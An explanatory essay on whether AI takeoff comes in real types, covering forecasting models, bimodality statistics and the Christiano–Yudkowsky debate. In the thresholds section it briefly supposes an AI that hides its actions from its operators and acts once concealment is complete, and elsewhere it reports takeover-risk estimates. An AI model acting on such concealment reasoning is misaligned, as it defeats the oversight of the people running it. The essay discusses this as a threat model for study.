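# Types of AI takeoff: real clusters or points on a continuum?

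## What AI takeoff is, and what would make its types real

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Nobody has yet observed one from beginning to end. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine good enough at design builds a better machine, which in turn builds a better one. Later writers have sorted hypothetical takeoffs into types, including fast and slow, hard and soft, continuous and discontinuous, and external and internal.

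Some classifications follow real gaps. Bats and whales are both mammals, but no series of living animals runs gradually from one to the other. Other classifications divide a continuous range, as when a tax rate rises at an income of 50,000 even though many people earn 49,000 and many earn 51,000. Types of takeoff could be like either, and the answer may differ from one set of types to the next.

### Timelines, self-improvement and diffusion

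A timeline is the time from now until a given AI milestone. It is easy to confuse with the length of takeoff, but a person can expect a short timeline and a long takeoff, or the reverse. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, separates the two at the arrival of an AI that can take over AI research. The time until then is the timeline, and the time from then to superintelligence (AI well above the best humans at nearly every mental task) is takeoff.

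Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective workforce in AI research and development (R&D), and that workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge it again. RSI in the weak sense, where AI does part of the work, is already happening, since AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. But the best systems still can't do some research tasks, so people have to do them. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that RSI has no single starting moment, though it is useful to speak of a time by which it has clearly begun.

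Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and people. A capability can exist in one company's data centre for years before it changes anyone's job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, therefore distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects society. Productivity gains from electricity spread across American manufacturing two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure measures adoption rather than productivity, so the comparison somewhat overstates the difference in speed. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

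### When it starts, how long it lasts, how smooth it is

Arguments about takeoff often don't separate when it starts, how long it lasts and how smooth it is. A takeoff could begin in 2028 and last ten years, or begin in 2045 and last six months.

The starting date and length of takeoff are related, but whether fast takeoffs go with early or late dates depends on what one holds constant. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, explains why in the post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. If human-level AI turns out to be easy to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster. But if the difficulty of human-level AI is fixed, a slower takeoff means that useful, less capable AI arrives earlier, helps with the research, and brings human-level AI forward. In Davidson's model, with difficulty fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays its end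 by about three years.

The continuity of a takeoff is a separate question from its speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but still continuous, since each point is close in height to the point a millimetre away. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed and continuity as two questions and illustrates all four combinations, including a slow takeoff with sudden jumps. But many people say "fast" when they mean "discontinuous", and what the researcher Paul Christiano calls a "slow takeoff" would be very fast by any ordinary standard.

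### Where the clock starts and stops

Measuring how long takeoff lasts requires choosing when it starts and ends. In the report behind the post *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) says he knows of no "very principled way" to do this. One option is to use economic growth, for example by counting the years it takes to rise from 5 percent a year to 30 percent. That is easy to measure, but AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks kept economic growth flat.

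Davidson measures takeoff by the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The 20 percent threshold is a judgement call. One lucky success, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach a threshold of 5 percent, while AI might already have transformed the economy before it reached 50 percent.

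Other definitions of takeoff start and end later. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sets out a series of milestones. An Automated Coder can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the human researchers obsolete too. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group counts an AI as superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Takeoff can be measured between any two of these milestones, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify restraint in AI development, measures it from the Automated Coder to the top-expert-dominating AI.

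The lengths that come out are very different:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 100% of them | 3 years (median) | Davidson |
| AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in software and hardware R&D | 100% of them | 5 years (median) | Davidson |
| AI equals professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI far exceeds humans at nearly all of them | Under 1 year (best guess) | Davidson |
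| Firms actually use AI for 20% of economic tasks | Over 95% of them | About 10 years, if AI pursues the goals people intend | *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* |
| Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | 18 months at full speed | *Agreements Have a Clock* |

The first four rows all come from Davidson, whose beliefs about a single process give a takeoff of under a year or of ten years, depending on the start and end points. The first two rows differ because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. A takeoff measured from the automation of research therefore starts earlier, when less AI labour is available to speed up progress.

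The choice of when takeoff starts and ends affects whether it looks continuous, as well as how long it lasts. If the pace of progress rises sharply on the day AI takes over the last of the research, an observer whose takeoff ends that day sees steady progress throughout, and one whose takeoff begins that day sees steady progress at a higher rate. Both will report a continuous takeoff, and only someone who looks at the days on either side will see the change. So two writers who disagree about whether takeoff comes in distinct types may have looked at different parts of the same curve.

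Timelines have the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues report that one survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates differ by 69 years for two milestones that sound similar, although the second also requires employers to deploy the machines.

### Two kinds can look like one

A cluster is a group of cases that share several traits, with few cases between it and other groups. On a continuum, intermediate cases are as ordinary as the extremes, so any dividing line is a choice. The obvious test, plotting the cases and looking for two humps, can make a continuum look like clusters or clusters look like a continuum.

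Take two groups of equal size. Let each follow a bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the cases spread around their average), and let the averages of the two groups lie a distance *d* apart. Now pool them. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, give a short proof that the pooled curve has two peaks only if *d* is greater than 2σ. A bell curve bends downward, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its average, and bends upward further out. The point halfway between the two averages is *d*/2 from each. If *d*/2 is greater than σ, both curves bend upward there, so their sum does as well, and since the arrangement is symmetrical the halfway point is the bottom of a dip. If *d*/2 is smaller than σ, both curves bend downward and the halfway point is the top of a single hill. (In symbols, the curvature at the midpoint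 has the sign of *d*²/4σ² − 1.)

The heights of young men and women, taken together, form one hump, although human height is the standard classroom example of a two-humped distribution. In the American survey data that Schilling and colleagues used, men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.92, and women averaged 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75. The averages are 5.2 inches apart, but they would need to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two peaks. The combined distribution therefore has one peak even though the population consists of two groups that are easy to tell apart by other means.

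Even past the threshold, the second peak can be hard to see. At a separation of 2.4 standard deviations, the dip between the peaks is only about 9 percent of their height. It becomes obvious, at 36 percent, when the separation is about 3. If the groups are unequal in size, with 30 percent of the cases in one and 70 percent in the other, a second peak appears only when their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. This matters for takeoff because one type might well be much rarer than the other.

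It is just as easy to see separate groups where there are none. A photograph from 1914 shows 175 students at a Connecticut college lined up by height, and the line has two clear peaks even though all the students were men. In another class, 77 men reported their own heights, and there was a spike at six feet, most likely because some students an inch or two shorter rounded up. A small sample can produce a peak with no separate group behind it, and so can a preference for round numbers, which AI forecasters share.

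Measuring several traits can make clusters easier to detect. Suppose two groups differ by 1.5 standard deviations on each of four traits, which vary independently within each group. No single trait will show two peaks. But distances combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, so the centres of the groups are 1.5 × √4 = 3 standard deviations apart in the space of all four traits, and the distribution along the line joining them has a clear dip between two peaks.

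### How other sciences tell kinds from degrees

Since Karl Pearson in the 1890s, statisticians have tried to split a pooled distribution back into its parts. With a mixture model, they fit the data with one bell curve, then two, then three, and penalise each added curve because more curves can fit any data more closely. They take the number of curves with the best score after the penalty as the number of groups. But a single lopsided distribution may also need two bell curves for a good fit, and they would then count one group as two.

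Psychologists face this problem when they ask whether a disorder is a condition that people either have or lack, or the far end of something everybody has to some degree. Paul Meehl and co-workers developed taxometric analysis to answer it. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* explains that a "taxon" is a category with boundaries of its own, and that without a taxon people have to set the threshold by convention. One version of the method sorts patients by symptom C, divides them into slices, and measures the covariance of symptoms A and B within each slice. If there are two real groups, and a share *p* of a slice comes from the first, that covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the product of the differences between the groups on A and on B, plus any covariance within the groups. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, two real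 groups make the covariance peak in the slice that mixes them evenly, whereas a continuum leaves it roughly flat across slices.

The usual data requirements for this, given in *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, are that each symptom separate the supposed groups by at least 1.25 standard deviations and that the symptoms be much less correlated within the groups than in the whole sample. The answer is often a continuum. For example, *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, a study of traits such as lack of guilt and empathy, reports a score of 0.316 on an index where 0 means a clear continuum, 1 a clear category and 0.5 a tie.

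Finding groups with a clustering method doesn't show that the types are real, because most such methods will return groups from any data. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* applied one to data on children with autism or ADHD and found clusters that differed mainly in severity. This raised the possibility that the method had divided a continuum, so the study added a taxometric test that had not been planned. Readers have grounds to suspect that a neat list of takeoff types also divides a continuum.

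Philosophers offer another approach. On a view associated with Richard Boyd, a natural kind is a set of traits that some mechanism keeps together. Dogs share many features because descent and interbreeding keep producing those features together. No single feature is required, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. The mechanism gives us a reason to expect the next dog to resemble the last, which a list of traits alone would not. This is perhaps the more useful of the two approaches for takeoff, since one can study a mechanism without a large sample of cases.

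### Four tests

Putting the statistics and the philosophy together gives four questions to ask of any proposed set of types.

1. Do the traits go together? People often describe a hard takeoff as a package: it is sudden, RSI drives it, and it happens inside one project. The introductory site AISafety.info points out that a hard takeoff need not involve RSI and that RSI could be gradual, at least at first. This shows that the package can come apart, but not how often it would. (A tall man can weigh very little, and height and weight still go together.) What counts is whether learning one trait of a takeoff should change what one expects of the others.

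2. Are intermediate cases rare? Among past technologies one can count them. In a model, one can ask what share of the plausible inputs leads to a middling result. Examples of the extremes prove nothing here, since every continuum has extremes.

3. Does the grouping survive a change of measure? Consider four takeoffs that last one week, eight weeks, sixty-four weeks and about ten years. On an axis marked off in years, the first three huddle near zero and the fourth stands alone, which looks like two types. On an axis where each step multiplies the time by eight, all four are evenly spaced. The same can happen when one moves from AI capability to economic output, or shifts the end points of takeoff. A real gap ought to show on more than one reasonable scale.

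4. Does a mechanism explain the gap? There should be some reason why takeoffs avoid the middle, such as a feedback loop that either dies out or runs away. Without one, a gap in the evidence may be an accident of which cases people happened to examine.

A set of types can pass some of these tests and fail others. Men and women fail the second test on height alone but would pass it on a combination of traits. A more awkward case is a set of types with a good mechanism but many cases in the middle, such as chain reactions in uranium. Each splitting atom causes, on average, *k* further atoms to split. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1, so there are two different kinds of behaviour with an exact boundary between them. Yet *k* can take any value, and at *k* = 1.001 the number of splitting atoms rises by only 0.1% in each generation, which is hard to tell from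 no growth over a few generations. Chain reactions in uranium therefore clearly pass the fourth test but may fail the second.

### Futures, regimes and camps

"Takeoff comes in types" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The claim that takeoff has real types can be about possible futures, meaning that most of the ways takeoff might go fall into a few groups, with little probability in between. It can also be about regimes. A regime is a range of a model's settings over which the model behaves in one way, bounded by a threshold where the behaviour changes in kind, as at *k* = 1. Growth models of AI research contain such a threshold, which depends on whether the returns to research outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. As the uranium example shows, a model can have sharply distinct regimes even when its outcomes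 form a continuum.

Finally, it can be a claim about camps of opinion. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers remain divided over whether recursive improvement and intelligence explosions are possible, and over their timing and risks. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement about advanced AI to differing definitions, but they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions. Such camps may be real but still be weak evidence about the futures themselves, because people who talk mostly to each other come to agree, and clear positions do better in debates than muddled ones. Two schools of economists could forecast inflation of 2 percent and 8 percent, for example, while every rate in between remains possible. Opinion could also form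 a single cluster even though the futures divide in two, if everybody hedged towards the middle.

### What can serve as evidence

Taxometric studies use hundreds or thousands of people. No AI takeoff has been completed, so no one can run such a study on takeoffs. The evidence has to come from models, forecasts, past technologies and the present case, each of which can mislead in a different way.

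When a model's results fall into two clusters, the gap between them may come from the equations or from the assumptions fed into them. If the assumptions were already in two clusters, we learn nothing new from the results. If the assumptions were spread smoothly, the equations produced the gap, and the result is informative to the extent that the equations are right. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's settings are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked the usual growth equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates that an intelligence explosion would involve.

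Forecasts show what people believe, with the complications just described. Past technologies are real cases, but it is not obvious which of them resemble AI. Chips, for example, have long helped engineers design better chips, so feedback by itself is not new. On Chan and colleagues' account, the new element may be how much of the work AI would do in producing its own successors. The current development of AI is a single, unfinished case. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that it is "tricky" to say precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion, so observers could disagree about whether one had begun even if they had all the data.

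### Why planners should care

A government that treats "fast" and "slow" as the only types of takeoff might make two plans. The plan for a takeoff lasting days would include emergency powers to shut down data centres, and the plan for one lasting decades would include new schools and retraining for displaced workers. If takeoff then lasted eighteen months, that would be far too long to live under emergency powers, but too short to educate a generation of children or establish legal and institutional safeguards, which Chan and colleagues warn can take years. Measures such as standing inspection arrangements and agreements that governments can revise every few months would suit this takeoff better, but the government would have prepared neither because it planned only for the two extremes.

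Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments ask how to prepare for a range of possible AI futures, instead of when human-level AI will arrive. thezvi similarly rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

But if the types are real, spreading effort evenly over the range is also a mistake, because much of it goes to very unlikely futures. A town that faces either drought or flood gains little from preparing for average rainfall. It needs both a reservoir and a flood wall, so a planner there would be right to draw up two separate plans.

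## Fast or slow, continuous or discontinuous

The most familiar way to sort takeoffs is by how long they last. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures this from human-level AI and defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. Bostrom based these classes on what people could do in the time available. In a few days, they could do little except carry out existing plans. In a year or two, governments could react, but probably without building new institutions. Several decades would give them enough time to do that too.

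The boundaries therefore come from the speed of human institutions. If parliaments and regulators worked ten times faster, the useful boundaries would move, even though AI had not changed. These divisions are sensible for planning, but they give no reason to expect actual takeoffs to leave gaps between the categories. For example, a takeoff of three weeks falls between "days" and "months", and there is no obvious reason why that length should be unlikely.

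### The doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a way to distinguish slow takeoff from fast without agreeing on when AI reaches human level. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if it doesn't. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve the fastest economic growth in history.

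The four-year period must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any one-year doubling would satisfy the test, because output would also at least double over any four-year period containing that year, unless it shrank over the other three years.

Here are two imaginary paths for the world economy:

| Year | Growth on path A | Growth on path B |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% | 10% |
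| 2032 | 15% | 15% |
| 2033 | 25% | 20% |
| 2034 | 30% | 30% |
| Output at the end of 2034, as a multiple of output at the start of 2031 | 2.06 | 1.97 |
| 2035 | 100% | 100% |
| Label | Slow | Fast |

The paths differ only in 2033, and at the end of 2035 economy A is about 4 percent larger than economy B. Someone living through one of them could hardly tell which it was. If statisticians later revised path B's growth in 2033 from 20 percent to 22, the takeoff's label would change from fast to slow years after it had happened. The test can also label a takeoff slow when most people would call it abrupt. For example, three ordinary years of 3 percent growth, followed by a year of 85 percent and a year of 100 percent, count as a slow takeoff because output slightly more than doubles over the first four years.

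The test is still useful for settling a bet, since any bet needs a line somewhere. Christiano set the threshold so that a fast takeoff would break with historical precedent, which can be checked. In an article for AI Impacts, a research group that looks to history for clues about AI, Daniel Kokotajlo extended the test to longer periods. He searched for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. But this case technically fails the test, because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen, so the later growth was partly a recovery. A better candidate is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, when output seems to have doubled without having doubled over the previous 24,000 years, though Kokotajlo notes that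 records for that time are sparse. So there is perhaps one precedent for a fast takeoff, and it depends on estimates of hunter-gatherers' economic output.

### Is world output the right measure?

Kokotajlo, who now works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, has also argued against using world output at all. He argues that people hoping to influence the outcome should care most about the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change it. AI could bring about that point well before growth accelerates, in which case a government watching growth figures would see nothing unusual until it was too late to act. thezvi also lists the time until AI has some impact in the physical world and the time until the point of no return as separate things to forecast.

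There are also problems with how output responds to technology. A new technology can lower measured output at first, while firms spend money on reorganising and have little to show for it. And output depends heavily on whatever doesn't improve. Suppose half of the spending on a fixed basket of goods goes on things that AI can make cheaper, and the other half on things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If it makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys 2 times as many. An enormous difference in technology has almost disappeared from the statistic. (Official statistics update the basket over time, which reduces the problem without removing it.)

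Conversely, steady progress in AI can produce a sudden change in output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. As long as the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely affects the total.

Suppose the AI part of the economy starts at one thousandth the size of the rest, and the rest grows by 3 percent a year. If the AI part triples every year, the whole economy grows by 3, 4, 5, 8, 16, 37 and 78 percent in the first seven years, and by more than 100 percent in the eighth. Output has tripled over the four years before the eighth, so this is a slow takeoff. If the AI part instead grows fivefold every year, the whole economy grows by 3, 5, 12 and 44 percent in the first four years, and by more than 100 percent in the fifth. Output has grown by only 75 percent over the four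 years before the fifth, so this is a fast takeoff. The AI part grows at a constant rate in both cases, without a jump, and the label changes from slow to fast at some annual growth factor between three and five.

Christiano's side can reasonably answer that the disagreement over takeoff speed was always mainly about what the world will be like when superintelligence arrives. If weaker AI has already transformed the economy, governments, firms and safety researchers will have had years of practice and a strong reason to pay attention. A measure of AI ability alone doesn't capture this, and people can argue endlessly about whether a given system is "human-level", whereas neither side controls the figures for economic output. Using output also produces predictions in advance, because a slow takeoff requires AI revenue to become very large before growth explodes.

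Another option is to keep an economic definition but measure the value of assets instead of output, since asset values can rise as soon as investors anticipate AI's effects. A commenter on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on that definition. If annual AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, the takeoff would very likely be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the takeoff's speed would depend on how highly investors valued AI's prospects.

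World output seems roughly the right measure for studying a takeoff in hindsight, but the wrong one for warning of it. Someone looking back from 2060 could learn a lot from when output doubled, but someone deciding in 2027 whether to halt a training run could not.

### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano now expects much faster change than he used to. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. In lectures the same month, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warned of a high risk of takeover within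 three years, and compared the risk to a coin flip if companies build AI in the quickest and easiest way they can. He says these numbers are subjective, because there is no model or set of similar past events to calculate them from.

Two developments changed Christiano's mind. One was AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued that the advances in mathematics during October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. The other was evidence from METR and the AI company Anthropic that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over six to twelve months. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that the most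 obvious mistake in his past predictions was to expect slower progress, and that there is "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, never ruled out a fast one, so this need not mean he has changed sides. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's earlier account of the debate, reported that he gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. That was the chance that takeoff would be fast, whenever it came, so it isn't comparable with the one in three he now gives to superintelligence within a year. thezvi judges that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

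His own test depends heavily on timing, though. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and output doubles over the following year. The takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled between November 2023 and November 2027. Output grew by only a few percent a year over the first three of those years, so it would have to grow by more than 80 percent in the fourth. Current growth is nowhere near that rate, so this takeoff would be fast.

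By the doubling test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. A takeoff could be slow in this sense even if people had lost control of AI in 2027, because factories, permits and construction might hold back the economic effects for some years. Christiano argued in 2018 that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI and would already be changing the world. The first claim now looks right, since AI is making major contributions to mathematics. The second looks doubtful on the shortest timelines, because those systems may not have time to spread through the economy. A short timeline therefore makes a fast takeoff more likely by the doubling test, even if AI's abilities improve without jumps.

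### Measuring a jump

Technological progress always comes in steps, since engineers finish one machine and then another. The difference between "continuous" and "discontinuous" progress is therefore a matter of how large the steps are, not a strict either-or as in mathematics. Step size is usually measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record has been rising by 10 points a year and a new machine beats the trend by 50 points, that machine delivered five years of progress at once.

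If a quantity doubles every *D* years and a new machine beats the trend by a factor of *F*, the jump equals *D* × log₂ *F* years of progress at the trend rate. An eightfold jump is three doublings, which equals six years of progress if the trend doubles every two years, but only one year if it doubles every four months. The same leap in ability therefore counts as a smaller discontinuity when progress is already fast. During a rapid takeoff, a system far better than the one before it could be right on trend.

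AI Impacts studied jumps in past technologies by fitting the earlier trend in each case and calculating how many years that trend would have taken to reach the new value. It found ten events that robustly gained more than a century of progress on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 others whose jumps were smaller or less robust. Large jumps therefore happen, but ten is a small number for a study that searched much of the history of technology for them. Forethought, a research organisation, states in *The first type of transformative AI?* that technological progress rarely has large discontinuities, and infers that AI systems short of human level will probably be capable enough to cause a lot of change.

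Google DeepMind's 2025 technical approach to the safety of advanced AI includes a related working assumption, "approximate continuity". This means that general AI ability will not leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. The history of technology supports this assumption, as does the fairly regular improvement in AI performance as developers have used more computing power. If it holds, developers can test safety methods on today's systems and correct them before the next, slightly more capable systems arrive.

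A takeoff can be approximately continuous in DeepMind's sense and still be very fast, because this continuity concerns ability relative to inputs, and the inputs themselves could grow very quickly. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year, ability could rise as much in that year as it otherwise would in ten, without any step being out of proportion to the effort behind it. A safety team would still have small steps to learn from, but each step might last a few weeks, which could be too short to learn much.

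### Thresholds

The main argument against expecting continuity is that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in a discussion of Christiano's 2018 essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agrees with Christiano that a slightly worse AI would probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, but rejects the claim that it would have almost as large an effect on the world.

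He points out that the first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so, but this gave nobody any useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but those weren't machines that flew at a fifth of its speed. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, added only a little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in Go performance.

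Some of Yudkowsky's thresholds depend on an AI's surroundings rather than its abilities. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely shortens its development, because trials and approvals take up nearly all of the time. Faster design will keep making little difference until an AI can get past the approvals. Similarly, an AI that wants to act without its operators' knowledge has good reason to wait and do nothing suspicious if it can hide only 95 percent of what it does. Once it is certain that it can hide everything, it has reason to act. A small improvement in concealment would then cause the entire change in behaviour, and the operators would see no milder version of it beforehand.

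Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but chimpanzees have developed nothing close to human technology. Christiano argues that this is because evolution did not select animals for the kind of usefulness that technology has. Traits that aren't being optimised often change erratically, he says, while AI developers will optimise for usefulness directly, so it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a modest change to a brain can open up a huge range of new skills at once. Developers might find a change like that before ordinary AI has had time to transform the economy.

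It is hard to say which side is right, but the answer probably depends on how many thresholds there are and how far apart they lie. If AI must pass a separate threshold for each of a thousand occupations, and these thresholds are spread over a wide range of ability, the thousand abrupt changes add up to a smooth curve. If a single threshold governs most of the effects, the curve jumps. Yudkowsky himself expects world output to stay on trend because many separate factors push it back towards its usual path. He expects this to hold until an AI can act outside the ordinary economy, and in his central scenario growth is still 5 percent a year when the world ends. Examples of thresholds in other fields show that a jump is possible, but not that AI has one dominant threshold instead of many scattered ones.

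Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question that would test their disagreement sooner. One question they found was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance, and Christiano at first gave it less than 4 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's readiness to be surprised, but it is weak evidence about discontinuity. Christiano had said that he couldn't easily derive the forecast from a trend line, and steady progress that was faster than he expected would have led to the same result.

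### The dispute over the word "slow"

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), another LessWrong post, complains that people had come to use "slow" for smooth takeoffs. A smooth takeoff might well finish earlier in calendar time, because AI helps with AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody makes serious use of AI for that purpose until near the end. Its author had spent years assuming that "slow takeoff" meant one that would take longer to arrive, and feared that policymakers would assume the same and conclude that they had plenty of time.

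Yudkowsky had objected to this framing three years earlier. A slow takeoff brings large effects sooner only if one fixes the date at which superintelligence becomes possible. People who believe in slow takeoff also tend to put that date later, so they expect the large effects to be further away. Davidson's model is consistent with both claims, because its result depends on whether one holds the difficulty of human-level AI fixed.

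Some readers defended the old terms. One pointed out that a train can be faster than a car and still arrive later if it leaves later, and that the length of the journey is what matters if you are carrying an ice cream cake. Another reader noted that someone who asks how soon you can be in New York doesn't want to hear that the "fastest" flight is the one that lands last. People discussing AI usually begin with the same kind of question, about how soon it will arrive.

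The post ran a poll on replacement terms. Besides "smooth" and "sharp", the options included "soft" and "hard", "long" and "short", "continuous" and "discontinuous", "steep" and "shallow", "predictable" and "unpredictable", and "hare" and "tortoise". Each had some drawback. "Long" and "short" sound like they describe timelines, "continuous" has too many syllables to catch on, and "smooth" and "soft" suggest something gentle that ordinary people would have time to understand. One commenter offered "exponential" and "explosive" to avoid that suggestion. Another proposed "economic" and "atomic", depending on whether AI first transforms the economy or does something drastic in the physical world. A third preferred to ask whether progress happens externally or internally.

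A more basic objection was that any pair of labels carries only one bit of information. The commenter who raised this wrote that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. Even Christiano's version has no agreed length. One participant in the discussion remembered it as the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, or about a year and a half, while another thought Christiano had expected something more like five to ten years.

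The alternative is to name two milestones and give the time between them. The commenter who made the one-bit objection cared most about the time between senior people in government realising what is coming and a set of AI systems being able to take over the world if they wanted to. Governments might take unprecedented steps in that period, so its length matters for planning them. Another commenter wanted to measure the time from AI that triples the labour going into research to AI that makes the top human scientists obsolete. The simplest suggestion was to speak of a "months-long" or "years-long" takeoff.

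One participant proposed three numbers for the successive waits until transformative AI, human-level AI and superhuman AI. Counting from mid-2024, their own were 1.5, 1 and 0.5 years, and a friend's were 4, 2 and 0.1. Other people the participant had talked to seemed to expect something like 20 years, then 80, then never. The friend expects a faster takeoff than the participant from human-level to superhuman AI (about five weeks against six months), but a slower one from transformative to superhuman AI (2.1 years against 1.5). The labels "fast" and "slow" can't express this difference, and neither can a single scale from slow to fast until somebody specifies which milestones takeoff runs between.

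A takeoff can be both fast and smooth. One commenter imagined that early transformative AI requires 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations and superintelligence requires 10³⁴. Both would be far off because they need so much computing. But superintelligence would need only about three times as much as early transformative AI, so developers might get from one to the other within a year just by using more computers, with no discontinuity along the way.

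One reader, however, was content to use "fast" and "slow", and "smooth" and "sharp", as names for directions on a scale. People use "hot" and "cold" this way, without asking at what temperature one becomes the other. The suggestion seems adequate for most everyday purposes, provided that the people comparing two takeoffs have the same milestones in mind.

### Applying the four tests

The traits of a takeoff go together to some extent. The commenter who wanted to measure the time between milestones also observed that they are quite correlated, since a very short takeoff leaves little time for economic effects before AI is far beyond human level. Learning that a takeoff will be short should therefore make a four-year doubling seem less likely. Speed and smoothness are much less closely linked, as the example of the 10³⁴ operations illustrates. Takeoffs that lay on a continuum would also show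 this kind of correlation, just as taller people tend to be heavier.

There is no sign that intermediate cases are rare. Forecasts of takeoff length include weeks, months, a year and a half, and five to ten years, and paths A and B show how close a path can lie to the line between fast and slow. Evidence on jumps in past technologies also fits this, since AI Impacts found many more small or doubtful discontinuities than large and robust ones. If there were two real kinds of progress, it might have found many tiny steps, a few enormous ones and little in between.

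The classification does worst when the measure changes. On a logarithmic scale from one minute to one century, a factor of about 50 million, Bostrom's fast takeoffs, which last from a minute to a week, fill more than half the range, but on a linear scale they fill almost none of it. A takeoff can also be gradual in AI ability and sudden in world output, or the reverse. One LessWrong commenter suggested measuring AI's speed relative to people who are themselves learning from AI and using it. On that measure, an intelligence explosion that takes a year could be slow if humans kept up. The size of a discontinuity also depends on the trend it is compared to, even when the machine is the same.

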